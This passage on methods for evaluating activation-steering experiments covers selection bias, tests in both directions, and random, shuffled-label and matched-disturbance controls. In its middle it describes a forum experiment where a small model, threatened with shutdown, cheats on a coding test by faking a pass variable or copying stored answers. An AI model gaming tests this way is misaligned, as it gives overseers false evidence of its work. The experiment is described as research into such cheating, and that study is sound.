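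With held-out selection, the contrast shift rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. This trend is not significant, but Wu and colleagues say they have not ruled one out. The interval is consistent with a moderate rise, and they estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. They also note that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs and so may differ in more than size.

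The uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests, because Wu and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling concepts, which does not capture how much one model differs from the next. A straight line through the five averages in the table has a slope of about 0.3 with a standard error of about 1.3, so five models that vary this much provide very little evidence about the effect of size in either direction.

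The evidence that steering works at every size is much stronger. The average contrast shift was significantly above zero in all five Qwen3 models and in the five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Among those larger models, it ranged from 4.5 for Llama-3.1-70B to 22.9 for Gemma-2-27B. Wu and colleagues tested the larger models on a coarser grid of layers and strengths, so they do not compare their pass rates with those of the other models.

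These shifts are huge, however, and some probably come from models that steering had already broken. A contrast shift of 13 nats multiplies the ratio of two probabilities by more than 400,000. Steering strengths on the main grid ranged from 0.25 to 4 times the norm. In a sample from Llama-3.1-8B, a Paris vector at 0.2 turned a short story towards the Eiffel Tower and left it fluent, but at 0.35 the model just repeated "Parisian". That is one concept on one prompt, and the fluent range varies between concepts. But the selection rule was based only on the largest effect, with no penalty for damage, so it could pick strengths outside the fluent range. The audit is good evidence that these vectors favour their own concept over its partner, but weaker evidence of how steerable the models are at strengths people would use.

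A smaller problem is that the best layer could be deeper than any on the main grid. Every Qwen3 model did best at about 0.8 of its depth, the deepest layer on that grid. However, a separate sweep to 0.9 also found the largest effects in late layers. Wu and colleagues add that the original depth of two thirds was never selected, but the main grid did not include it.

### Choosing the operating point

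Selecting the best of many settings inflates the measured effect, even if steering does nothing. Suppose an experimenter tries 15 combinations of layer and strength, the true shift is zero for all of them, and each measured shift has a standard error of 0.3 nats. If the errors are independent, the largest measured shift will average about 0.5 nats. Neighbouring settings usually have similar errors, so the bias is often smaller, but reporting the highest score as the effect still uses the same data to choose the setting and estimate its effect. Measuring the chosen setting again on fresh data removes this bias.

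The selection data must also be large enough to identify a good setting. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tries whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then searches around the best one in steps of 0.1. At each stage it keeps the setting whose outputs show the most of the desired trait, sensibly requiring an average coherence score of at least 75. Starting with a coarse search saves computation, but that search tests each setting on only five questions, too few to distinguish similar strengths reliably.

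*Playing Devil's Advocate* splits its questions into halves, chooses a steering strength on one half and keeps it fixed for the other. It repeats this with several random splits and uses the strength chosen most often. Because the splits overlap, only 85% to 88% of the final test questions had not been used to choose the strength. Splitting the questions once at the start would have avoided the overlap.

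Raj's procedure is the most careful of these. Raj chooses the layer where the best gains in each direction on validation questions have the largest sum, then picks the strength that gives the largest gain while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. Zero is a permitted strength, so the search can end with no steering. Raj then freezes both choices, tests them on new questions, and does not select again if they fail.

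The gains on the validation and test questions had a rank correlation of 0.945, so the vectors that worked best during selection generally also worked best on the test questions. A rank correlation would not detect an equal drop in all their gains, however. Avoiding damage was harder: with a budget of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the selected settings both kept their effect and stayed within budget on new data. This share rose to 72.7% with a budget of 3 points and 76.8% with 5. Each benchmark had between 1,172 and 1,500 test questions, so sampling error alone could be close to 1 point, which may explain many of the failures at the tightest budget.

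The same approach works for token probabilities:

1. Split the prompts into a selection set and a test set before steering anything, and keep both separate from the text used to build the vector. If the claim is about concepts in general, split the concepts too, as Wu and colleagues did.
2. Measure the average norm at each candidate layer and set the strengths as fractions of it. Include several below 0.25, since fluent text may end around there.
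3. Run every combination of layer and strength on the selection set. Discard those that exceed a limit on damage, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy on ordinary text, and choose that limit in advance.
4. Take the remaining combination with the largest mean contrast shift. If it is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid and repeat this step on the selection set.
5. Freeze the layer and strength, run the test set once, and report the result even if the effect has disappeared.

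Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest shortening the search by first finding the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt, then searching only below it. The experimenter can also run the other strengths on the test set at the frozen layer and plot the results, as long as the headline result remains the one at the frozen strength.

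## Testing in both directions

A run at a single strength +α gives a shift but does not show how much of it comes from the concept, since almost any large push changes the output somewhat. Running the opposite intervention helps, because a concept effect should reverse and general disruption should not. However, "opposite" can mean several things, and people use the word "symmetric" for at least four different checks:

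- Add the vector, then subtract it on the same prompts. If +α favours Paris, −α should disfavour it.
- Steer towards Paris with one vector and towards Tokyo with another. The log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Tokyo" should rise in one run and fall in the other.
- Add a feature where it is absent, and remove it where it is present.
- Hold the target and the control to the same criterion, counting shifts in either direction if either would support the claim.

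A vector can pass one of these and fail another, so a paper should specify which it ran.

### Adding and subtracting the same vector

Write s(+α) and s(−α) for the contrast shifts at the two signs. They split into two parts:

directional part = [s(+α) − s(−α)] / 2

common part = [s(+α) + s(−α)] / 2

The common part plus the directional part gives back s(+α), and the common part minus the directional part gives s(−α).

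If the shifts are +2.0 and −1.6, the directional part is 1.8 and the common part is 0.2, which suggests a concept effect. If the shifts are +1.5 and +1.3, the directional part is 0.1 and the common part is 1.4. Paris gains on its control in both directions, which suggests general disruption, such as a flattened distribution that raises the probability of the rarer word relative to the more common one.

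Some studies report only the difference between the two ends, which is twice the directional part and leaves out the common part. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues trained a probe to recognise correct answers on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. They then steered Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction on the other 617 questions. The error rate was 0.56 without steering, 0.52 at α = +5 and 0.61 at α = −5. Accuracy therefore shifted by about +4 and −5 percentage points, so the directional part is 4.5 points and the common part is −0.5 points.

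Cho and colleagues report a swing of +9.1 points from one end to the other in Qwen2-7B, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. Five other models also had positive swings, and the range across all six was 2.8 to 10.0 points. This is good evidence for a directional effect, but a random push could still raise the error rate without producing a large swing. If it added ten points of error at both ends, the swing would be zero. This did not happen in Qwen2-7B, where the error rate stayed near its unsteered value under the random pushes. For the other five models, Cho and colleagues give only the swings.

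A forum post, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, shows how much a swing can leave out. In its experiment, Gemma-2-2B was told that it was on its last attempt at a coding test and would be shut down if it failed. The model could cheat, for example by setting a variable that faked a pass or by copying stored answers. The post tested steering with a vector for calm and confidence, and with another built from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model counted as cheating, and the two parts calculated from those percentages.

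| Vector | Way to cheat | −α | Unsteered | +α | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and confident | Fake variable | 4 | 26 | 44 | 20 | −2 |
| Calm and confident | Stored answers | 0 | 46 | 8 | 4 | −42 |
| Authorisation | Fake variable | 34 | 76 | 66 | 16 | −26 |
| Authorisation | Fake web request | 20 | 65 | 72 | 26 | −19 |

The first two rows use the same vector. Its effect is almost entirely directional with the fake variable, but with stored answers, steering with either sign nearly eliminates cheating. The swing in the second row is +8 points, which on its own would look like a weak concept effect. The post treats the third row as a successful test in both directions because the swing is 32 points, although it also notes that cheating was highest without steering. The model still completed a harmless control task at every strength of the authorisation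 vector, so a broken model does not explain the common part there.

The post is weak evidence about language models in general because it has one author and covers one small model, its two judge models agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, and the forum's automated filter rejected it under a rule against AI-written text. Its numbers still illustrate the arithmetic. With 50 answers per cell, the standard error from sampling is up to 5 points for the directional part and up to 9 for the common part. The common part is noisier because it depends on the unsteered rate, which cancels out of the directional part. Chance could easily produce a common part of −2 but not one of −42.

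### Why a real effect can be lopsided

Some of the asymmetry between the two directions comes from the score itself. The score can change by different amounts in each direction even if steering adds exactly 1.5 to the logit for "Paris" with one sign, subtracts 1.5 with the other, and has no other effect.

| Paris before | Score | Shift at +α | Shift at −α | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
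| 0.02 | Probability | +0.064 | −0.015 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| 0.02 | Log-probability | +1.43 | −1.48 | 1.46 | −0.03 |
| 0.50 | Log-probability | +0.49 | −1.01 | 0.75 | −0.26 |
| Either | Log-odds | +1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

On the probability scale, the floor at zero creates a common part more than half as large as the directional part. Converting to log-odds removes this artefact. It can also show when a floor or ceiling doesn't explain an imbalance. In the last row of the cheating table, the rate could rise by at most 35 points but fall by up to 65, so some imbalance was likely. But the shifts are still unequal in log-odds, at +0.3 and −2.0.

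A response that curves will also produce a common part. Near zero strength, the shift is roughly

s(α) ≈ aα + bα²

where aα is the directional part and bα² the common part. Halving α halves the first and quarters the second, so a test at a lower strength usually looks more symmetric. This does not reveal whether the common part was damage, because damage also grows roughly with the square of α near zero. Random vectors of the same length help with that, since they should produce a similar common part if the cause is damage.

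Adding and subtracting v may not be equally disruptive. If v points partly in the same direction as the activation h, adding it leaves the activation longer than subtracting it does. For example, if v is half as long as h and their cosine similarity is 0.3, adding v lengthens the activation by 24% and turns it by 23 degrees, while subtracting v shortens it by 3% and turns it by 29 degrees. Any difference in the resulting damage is included in the directional part, where it can be mistaken for an effect of the concept.

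Subtracting a concept also differs from leaving it out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a built-in module that shows how much each concept contributes to every token's logit. Subtracting a concept's contributions lowers the logits that the concept had raised, as intended, but also raises the logits it had lowered. Unrelated words whose logits the concept happened to lower can then dominate the text. The paper's remedy is to gate the subtraction so that it does not promote those words.

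SAE features have a similar problem because their activations are never negative in the usual designs. If a Paris feature is at zero on "My favourite city is", subtracting it creates a state that no activation of the feature can represent, and the model's response may have little to do with Paris. A weak or strange result at −α is therefore poor evidence against a feature that works well at +α.

The final complication is that the model may already show the behaviour. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) gave hospital discharge notes to eleven Qwen and Gemma models and asked which of 17 lettered disease categories the main diagnosis belonged to. They added a vector for the correct category at the final token, with strengths from ±1 to ±100, and measured the probability of the correct letter. On held-out notes, the best positive setting raised that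 probability in all eleven models, by 0.001 to 0.078, although the intervals for two Gemma models included zero. They report that negative strengths lowered it and conclude that the effect works in both directions.

A rise in the correct letter's probability is much better evidence than a fall. Qwen3-8B-Base gave the correct letter a probability of 0.376 before steering, well above the chance level of 0.059, so almost anything that disrupts the model will lower it. Random vectors of the same length lowered it by 0.035 in the pretrained Gemma-3-4B and by 0.025 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the layers of Qwen3-8B-Base that responded most, the probability varied by 0.283 across strengths, but the best setting raised it by only 0.069, so most of that range must have come from decreases. A decrease can be attributed to the concept only if −αv lowers the probability by more than random vectors do.

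Vaidyanathan and colleagues tabulate results only for positive strengths, so readers cannot calculate the common part. For the Gemma models, they also searched only positive strengths when choosing the layer and strength, which favours the positive side. Choosing them by the size of the directional part on the selection prompts treats both signs alike.

Shifts can be unequal for many ordinary reasons, so symmetry should count as evidence of a concept effect but not be required. A large directional part with a small common part supports a concept effect. A large common part calls for further checks, but a vector that raises the log probability of "Paris" by 2 nats when added and lowers it by 0.5 when subtracted may still represent Paris well.

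### Steering towards a paired concept

If the experimenter adds a Tokyo vector instead of subtracting the Paris vector (−αv), both runs push the model towards something it ordinarily represents. The arithmetic stays the same. If the Paris vector shifts the contrast between "Paris" and "Tokyo" by +3 and the Tokyo vector shifts it by +1, the directional part is 1 and the common part is 2. "Paris" gains on "Tokyo" even when the experimenter steers towards Tokyo. Perhaps both vectors mainly represent famous cities, and steering towards famous cities raises "Paris" more than "Tokyo".

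If the experimenter built both vectors by subtracting the same neutral average, half their difference is half the mean activation for Paris minus half the mean for Tokyo. The neutral average cancels, so oddities in the neutral sentences can't explain the directional part as long as the response is roughly linear.

Both runs are necessary, because the effect of A on B does not predict the effect of B on A. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards each of many behaviours affected the others in three models. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs where both were significant. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot predict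 both results for such a pair. The share might be lower for concepts that directly compete, like Paris and Tokyo, because the pairs tested were not matched opposites.

Two languages suit a test in both directions because a model usually writes in one or the other. *Steering the Language Axis* found a single direction separating English from Chinese at each layer, then pushed along it both ways. The model was writing English before the push towards Chinese, and mostly Chinese before the push towards English. Pushing an English answer further towards English would have shown little.

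At one layer of Qwen3.5-2B, steering raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994. With a random vector of the same length, the share was only 0.027. In the reverse test, steering cut the share from 0.890 to 0.001, while the random vector left it at 0.866. So the effect depended on the direction of the vector.

Steering towards English was still easier, as measured by the share of outputs, across all tested layers and strengths, that were at least 80% in the target language without much repetition.

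| Model and language pair | Away from English | Towards English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, Chinese | 0.066 | 0.825 |
| Llama 8B, Chinese | 0.137 | 0.365 |
| Gemma 12B, Chinese | 0.209 | 0.345 |
| Granite 8B, Chinese | 0.111 | 0.464 |
| Qwen 2B, Spanish | 0.232 | 0.447 |
| Llama 1B, Spanish | 0.202 | 0.359 |

The scoring may explain part of the gap for Chinese. An output counted as English if few of its characters were Chinese, so French text would also have passed. But the Spanish tests, which were scored by a language classifier, show the same pattern. Between Chinese and Spanish, steering did not consistently work better one way than the other, so a general preference for English is the most likely explanation. Requiring equal effects both ways would have meant rejecting a steering direction that controls the language very well.

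### Adding a feature and removing it

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it as evidence that it is necessary. For a direction d of length 1, removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h ← h − (h · d)d

Removing the component of h along d differs from subtracting αd because the size of the change depends on how large that component already is. If h has no component along d, removal does nothing. The two tests therefore need different prompts. A test that adds a Paris feature needs a prompt unrelated to Paris, while a test that removes it needs a prompt that activates it, such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of".

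Comparing the raw shifts would also be misleading. Suppose adding 20 units of an SAE feature raises the log-odds of "Paris" by 3.0, and removing the feature where its activation is 4 lowers them by 0.8. The first shift is far larger, but removal has the larger effect per unit (0.20, compared with 0.15 for addition).

Removal also requires a decision about what counts as zero. *Steering the Language Axis* set the activation's position along the language direction to the average over English and Chinese sentences. At the last layer of Qwen3.5-2B, this cut the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176, while removal at early and middle layers changed little. The paper suggests that the model falls back on English when it loses the language signal. But the average lies between the two languages, so setting Chinese activations to it also pushes them part of the way towards English. Running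 the same test on English prompts would help decide between these explanations, because if the model falls back on English, those answers should stay in English.

Cho and colleagues erased the direction for correct answers and found that a classifier could no longer tell correct from incorrect answers in any of five models. In Qwen2-7B, the classifier's score fell from 0.91 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. They call the direction necessary, but the result shows only that the classifier needed it, not that erasing it changes the model's answers.

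Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues studied removal in much more detail in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). They removed one feature at a time from SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, in up to 64 contexts where the feature was active. Their baseline was the SAE's reconstruction with the feature left in, so the SAE's errors affected both runs equally. They recorded the change in logits across the whole vocabulary and checked whether it pointed the same way in every context.

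Of 10,632 features that helped encode a city's country and had measurable effects in at least eight contexts, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Among 239 features linked to tasks such as copying a word from the prompt, only 3 did. This is unsurprising for a copying feature, because removing it should lower the probability of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another.

These results do not rule out reliable measurements of concept tokens. Suppose removing a France feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 2, but also changes the other logits by a vector of length 4 that points in an unrelated direction each time. The average cosine similarity between two such changes is only 4/20, or 0.2, even though the logit of "France" falls every time. The contrast shift would detect this consistent fall. For 14 of the country features, though, the changes lay along one line but pointed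 in opposite directions in different contexts, so the sign of a token's shift could depend on the prompt. A removal test should therefore report the share of contexts in which the concept tokens' logits fell, alongside the average shift.

Features with no consistent direction can still matter a great deal. Hoang and colleagues tested a model on finding trigger words in a prompt and giving the matching label. Removing nine features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on questions the model had originally answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

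*Emotion steering moves cheat* tests one SAE feature associated with cheating in both directions. Holding the feature at zero raised cheating by about 25 points, and so did holding it at a high value. The directional part is therefore about 0 and the common part about 25, which is hard to reconcile with a feature that simply controls cheating. The post concludes that both interventions disrupted the model's deliberation. In tests of this kind, reconstruction error could also cause the pattern if both steered runs use the SAE's copy of the activation and the unsteered run does not. Hoang and colleagues' baseline prevents this.

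### Using the same criterion for target and control

A random vector is as likely to be generated as its negative, so the sign of its effect is arbitrary. This matters when a study subtracts the control's effect from the target's. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues measured a swing of +2.8 points for the learned direction and −4.5 for a random direction at right angles to it, and they report the difference, 7.3 points, as the specific effect. If the random vector had pointed the opposite way, its swing would have been +4.5 and the specific effect −1.7. Because the control's swing was larger in magnitude than the target's, this result gives little support to the learned direction in that model. The results for the two Qwen2 models are much stronger.

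It is safer to compare the absolute values, 2.8 and 4.5. A large shift from a random vector, in either direction, shows that a vector with no information about the concept can move the score that far. Wu, Zhao and Chen's pass rule for concept vectors treats random directions this way.

The target also needs a two-sided test if the claim doesn't specify a direction. "This vector favours Paris" implies a rise, so a fall of 3 nats counts against it. "This feature affects how likely the model is to mention Paris" allows a shift in either direction, but if random shifts are spread evenly around zero, about twice as many will pass a given threshold when both directions count.

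The absolute value should apply to the shift, not to the scores before and after steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) uses the absolute value of a social bias score because bias in either direction is harmful. That is sensible for measuring harm, but a score that steering moves by 0.4, from +0.2 to −0.2, then appears unchanged.

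## Comparing with control interventions

Adding a Paris vector may raise the probability of "Paris" for reasons unrelated to Paris. Perhaps any push of that size would do it, or any vector for a famous city. A control intervention tests one of these explanations, usually by replacing the steering vector with another that has the suspected property but wasn't built to represent Paris. The prompts, layer, token positions and concept tokens stay the same. (Control tokens work the other way round, since the vector stays the same and the tokens change.)

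| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model already favoured the concept | No steering |
| Any push of this length has the effect | A random direction of equal norm |
| Any vector made from these activations has the effect | A vector from shuffled labels |
| The vector disturbs the model more than a random one of equal length | A random direction scaled to disturb unrelated prompts equally |
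| Any meaningful direction has the effect | Another concept's vector |
| The vector favours an answer's label, whatever it means | The same vector with the answer labels reassigned |

### No steering and random directions

The unsteered run should use the same code as the steered run, with the steering strength set to zero. Otherwise, a change in batching or number format can shift the logits slightly and look like a small steering effect. If the steered run passes activations through an SAE, the unsteered run must too.

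To build a random direction of equal norm, the experimenter draws each coordinate of a vector z from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of v:

r = ‖v‖ z / ‖z‖

The model then runs with h + αr in place of h + αv. In thousands of dimensions, nearly every r is almost at right angles to v. The cosine between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for a residual stream with d = 4,096 dimensions.

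One random direction is too few, because some affect the score much more than others. The experimenter should draw many and compare the steering vector's effect with the spread of their effects as well as the average. The average can be close to zero even when individual random vectors have large effects, because r and −r are equally likely and their effects roughly cancel.

### Shuffled labels

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a vector built from real prompts tends to lie along the high-variance ones. A random vector doesn't, so testing whether any vector made from the same activations would have worked requires a different control, such as a vector built from shuffled labels.

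A CAA vector averages one activation difference, d_i, per pair of examples. For the control, the experimenter flips a coin for each pair and swaps the two labels if it lands heads. This reverses the sign of d_i:

v_shuffled = (1/n) Σ_i ε_i d_i, where each ε_i is +1 or −1 at random

When the labels are randomised, much of the average activation difference usually cancels, so the experimenter rescales the resulting control vector to the length of the steering vector v. The control then uses the same prompts, token positions and arithmetic as v, but its labels no longer identify which answer showed the behaviour.

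### Matching the disturbance

Random directions can be too weak a control because language models damp small random pushes. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B, it took a much smaller push along the mean difference between English and Mandarin text than along a random direction to change the late layers. This may be because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so it has to suppress small amounts of interference between them. Tiwari and colleagues' random interventions fit this pattern, since they hardly changed the output distribution.

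A steering vector can therefore beat a random vector of equal length just because the random one never got through. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, introduced a control that removes this advantage. They scale each random direction until it disturbs unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. They measure the disturbance by the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered output distributions, which they call κ. For small pushes,

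κ ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output distribution is to a change in each direction. If a random direction has a tenth of the steering vector's sensitivity, a vector in that direction has to be √10, or about 3.2, times as long as the steering vector to produce the same κ.

The formula also shows why this is a fairer comparison. If g is the gradient of the score, meaning the direction in activation space that raises it fastest, the shift in the score is roughly

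Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (g · v) / √(vᵀFv)

Two vectors with the same κ disturb the model equally overall, so they can differ only in how much of that disturbance moves the score. If they are matched on length instead, the overall disturbance can differ too.

The experimenter adjusts the strength of each random direction until κ falls within a narrow range, without looking at the behaviour score. Luo and colleagues accept a κ between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, averaged over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. Raj measures κ on only the next token, using 48 prompts from the six behaviours other than the one under test, and accepts values within 10% of the target. Because κ grows with the square of the strength α, that tolerance allows an error of only about 5% in α.

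The match holds only for the prompts used to make it. Two vectors that disturb the model's predictions equally on recipes could still disturb them by different amounts on questions about cities, so the unrelated prompts used for matching should resemble the test prompts in format.

Some random controls also reflect how activations vary, without using labels. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean from a set of real activations and sum them with random weights, which gives a vector that favours the directions in which activations vary most. Luo and colleagues draw random directions from the top eight principal components. Both are stronger baselines than an ordinary random vector, and neither needs contrasting pairs, so they can also serve as controls for SAE features.

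### Three controls at 109 operating points

In November 2026, Raj compared CAA vectors with three of these controls across four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility. The search for layers and strengths had produced 109 different nonzero operating points, all frozen before this test. At each point, Raj ran 20 random directions of equal norm, 20 vectors from shuffled labels and 20 random directions with matched KL. The score was the change in the two-option probability on held-out questions, with a positive score for an intended change.

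CAA's mean gain was 0.124, with a 95% interval from 0.105 to 0.144. The table lists each control's mean gain, then the share of operating points at which CAA beat the 97.5th percentile of that control's draws. The last row is an average across models, weighted by their number of operating points.

| Model | Points | CAA | Equal norm | Shuffled labels | Matched KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 0.168 | 0.004 (96%) | 0.002 (96%) | 0.014 (91%) |
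| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.088 | −0.001 (91%) | 0.003 (53%) | 0.000 (84%) |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 0.163 | 0.002 (100%) | 0.009 (70%) | 0.001 (80%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 0.081 | 0.000 (100%) | −0.011 (79%) | 0.001 (83%) |
| All | 109 | 0.124 | 0.001 (96%) | 0.001 (73%) | 0.003 (84%) |

The percentages are better evidence than the near-zero means. The effects of random vectors would average close to zero even if each were large, for the reason given above. The average could also be small if every random vector made the model more sycophantic, whichever way it pointed. Raj's scoring would count this as a gain at operating points meant to increase sycophancy and as a loss at those meant to reduce it, so the effect would largely cancel.

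The percentages don't have this problem. With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile lies between the largest and second-largest values, so a vector no better than the controls would exceed it roughly 5% to 10% of the time. CAA exceeded it at 53% or more of the points in every model and against every control. This is strong evidence that the labels matter, although the 109 points aren't independent, because they come from only 28 vectors, many used at several strengths.

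The comparison also favours CAA slightly. Raj chose each layer and strength to suit the CAA vector, and the controls had to use the same layer. A random vector might have done better at a different layer. Repeating the whole search for each control would test this, but would take much more computation. A smaller problem is that some random directions never reached the target KL. The search succeeded for 94.7% of them overall but only 82% in Mistral.

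Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, particularly in Llama 3.1. Part of CAA's effect there could come from the prompts rather than the behaviour, or the shuffled vectors could still contain the behaviour.

### When a control keeps part of the vector

Luo and colleagues measured how closely each control resembled the vector it was supposed to test. They steered Qwen3-14B at one layer with a CAA vector against sycophancy, which raised the difference between the logits of two answers by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions. They then tested 320 directions of each of three kinds, all with the same off-target KL.

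| Control | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws above 4.23 | Standard deviation of the cosine with the CAA vector | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random, within eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 | 25% |

A quarter of the shuffled vectors pointed in substantially the same direction as the real one. The four with larger effects than the real vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close to copies. Among the shuffled vectors, the rank correlation between effect and cosine with the real vector was 0.94.

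In the extreme case, every pair gives the same difference d. Shuffling the labels then gives d multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. Rescaling restores the full length, so the control is v or −v, except in the rare case where the signs cancel exactly. Real differences vary, but they often share a large component, such as the difference between answering "No" and answering "Yes".

More pairs do not solve the problem. Write u for the CAA vector scaled to length 1. The part of the shuffled vector along u shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but so does its total length, and rescaling cancels the two. The cosine's standard deviation is then approximately

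A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. Luo and colleagues calculated A as 0.61 for this vector, close to the measured 0.58. Over 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. All of them came from related Qwen models, but nothing in the derivation is specific to Qwen, so the same leakage could explain some of Raj's result for Llama 3.1.

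A vector that fails to beat the shuffled-label control may therefore still represent its concept. Luo and colleagues kept their negative verdict because they had fixed the rule in advance, but they acknowledge that the overlap limits what the comparison can distinguish. Experimenters should report the cosines, which need no further runs of the model. They can also give exactly half the pairs a positive sign and half a negative one, which cancels whatever all the pairs share. Luo and colleagues used this kind of balanced design in a later experiment, where a vector for switching from English to French beat all three controls in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. This shows that a vector can pass the test, and their other results would be uninformative if none could.

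Ordinary random directions caused a different problem in the sycophancy experiment. They hardly overlapped with the CAA vector, yet they raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect. Since r and −r are equally likely, any effect that reverses with the vector's sign should average out. Random vectors must therefore have tended to raise the score whichever way they pointed, which is the common part from the test in both directions. Flattening could do this if the sycophantic answer was the more likely one before steering.

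So random vectors aren't always neutral, and an experimenter who compares steering only with the unsteered run may credit the concept with part of a general disturbance. It is better to run every control at both signs as well and compare its directional part with that of the steering vector. Deducting 1.12 from 4.23 would be wrong here, because subtracting the CAA vector changed the score by −3.90, so its directional part was 4.07 and its common part only 0.17.

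### Another concept's vector

A vector can outperform all of these controls and still not be specific to its concept, like a Paris vector that mainly represents cities. A simple control for this is to make a vector for another concept with the same method, scale it to match the original's length or KL divergence, and measure how much it shifts the probability of the original concept's tokens.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show how much this can add to a random control. They steered with function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Each test prompt contained ten examples with scrambled answers, so the model couldn't easily work out the task. Steering was supposed to restore the task. They scored each intervention by how much it raised the right answer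 relative to an alternative. A score of 1 equals the gain from copying in activations from an unscrambled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

In Llama, a vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.82, and four other directions of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, a vector for putting verbs into the past tense scored 0.54, and a random direction scored 0.18. With only a random control, both vectors would have looked specific to their tasks. But in Qwen, a vector for another task scored at least 0.61, higher than the past-tense vector. Two other directions also scored above 0.61, though they are weaker evidence against specificity because they came from activations on the past-tense task.

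Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, so the result doesn't show that specific steering is generally harder in Qwen. The steering was also extreme. The Qwen vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the scrambled and unscrambled prompts, and the Llama vector was 26 times as long. At that size, several structured vectors might disrupt the scrambled answer in the same way.

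With several concepts, the experimenter can test every vector against every word list and put the results in a grid. Athmaram and colleagues did this for nine concepts in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, though they steered the routing rather than the activations. At each of 16 middle layers, they added a constant to the score of the expert most often selected for the concept's words. For the random control, they added the same constant to the score of a randomly chosen expert in each layer. The results for three of the concepts show why the whole grid is useful. The numbers are changes in log-odds relative to the random control.

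| Concept promoted | Effect on religion words | Effect on its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | +2.59 | +2.59 |
| Nature | +1.67 | −0.40 |
| Law | +0.70 | +0.55 |

Promoting religion raises the odds of religion words more than promoting nature or law does, which is good evidence that the religion intervention carries something about religion. Promoting nature multiplies the odds of religion words by about 5 but cuts the odds of nature words by a third. An experimenter who measured only religion words would conclude that it steers towards religion. Promoting law raises the odds of law words, but it raises the odds of religion words slightly more.

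The choice of control also changes the size of the religion effect. Against random experts it is 2.59, which means the odds are about 13 times as high. Against the nature intervention it is 2.59 − 1.67 = 0.92, or about 2.5 times as high. The first number measures the effect of promoting religion instead of arbitrary experts, and the second measures what religion adds beyond nature. The probability of religion words may be easy to raise in this model, and the nature control removes some of that advantage from the estimate.

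Athmaram and colleagues also used more closely matched experts as controls. The sevenfold rise in religion words over random experts shrank to 3.7-fold when the control experts were ones the model used as often as the religion experts. When the control experts instead matched the religion experts in output size, the ratio was 6.6, but on a second list of religion words it fell from 12.4 to 1.5. The effect remained in every comparison, but its size depended on the control.

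It is best to choose the other concepts before steering and to include at least one closely related concept and one unrelated one. For Paris, these might be Tokyo and pianos. If the Paris vector adds 1.5 nats to the contrast shift, the Tokyo vector adds 1.2, and the piano vector adds 0.1, then most of the effect applies to cities in general rather than to Paris specifically.

### Reassigning the answer labels

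To test whether steering favours an answer or only its letter, the experimenter has to keep the vector fixed and change which letter stands for which answer. Comparing the vector with another one can't distinguish the two.

Gao and colleagues tested their social-norms vectors in four models under all six arrangements of the letters. They scored each run twice, once by which letters were correct when the vectors were constructed and once by what the letters meant in the test. Both scores are changes in log-likelihood differences, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

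| Meanings of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards the old letters | Shift towards the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

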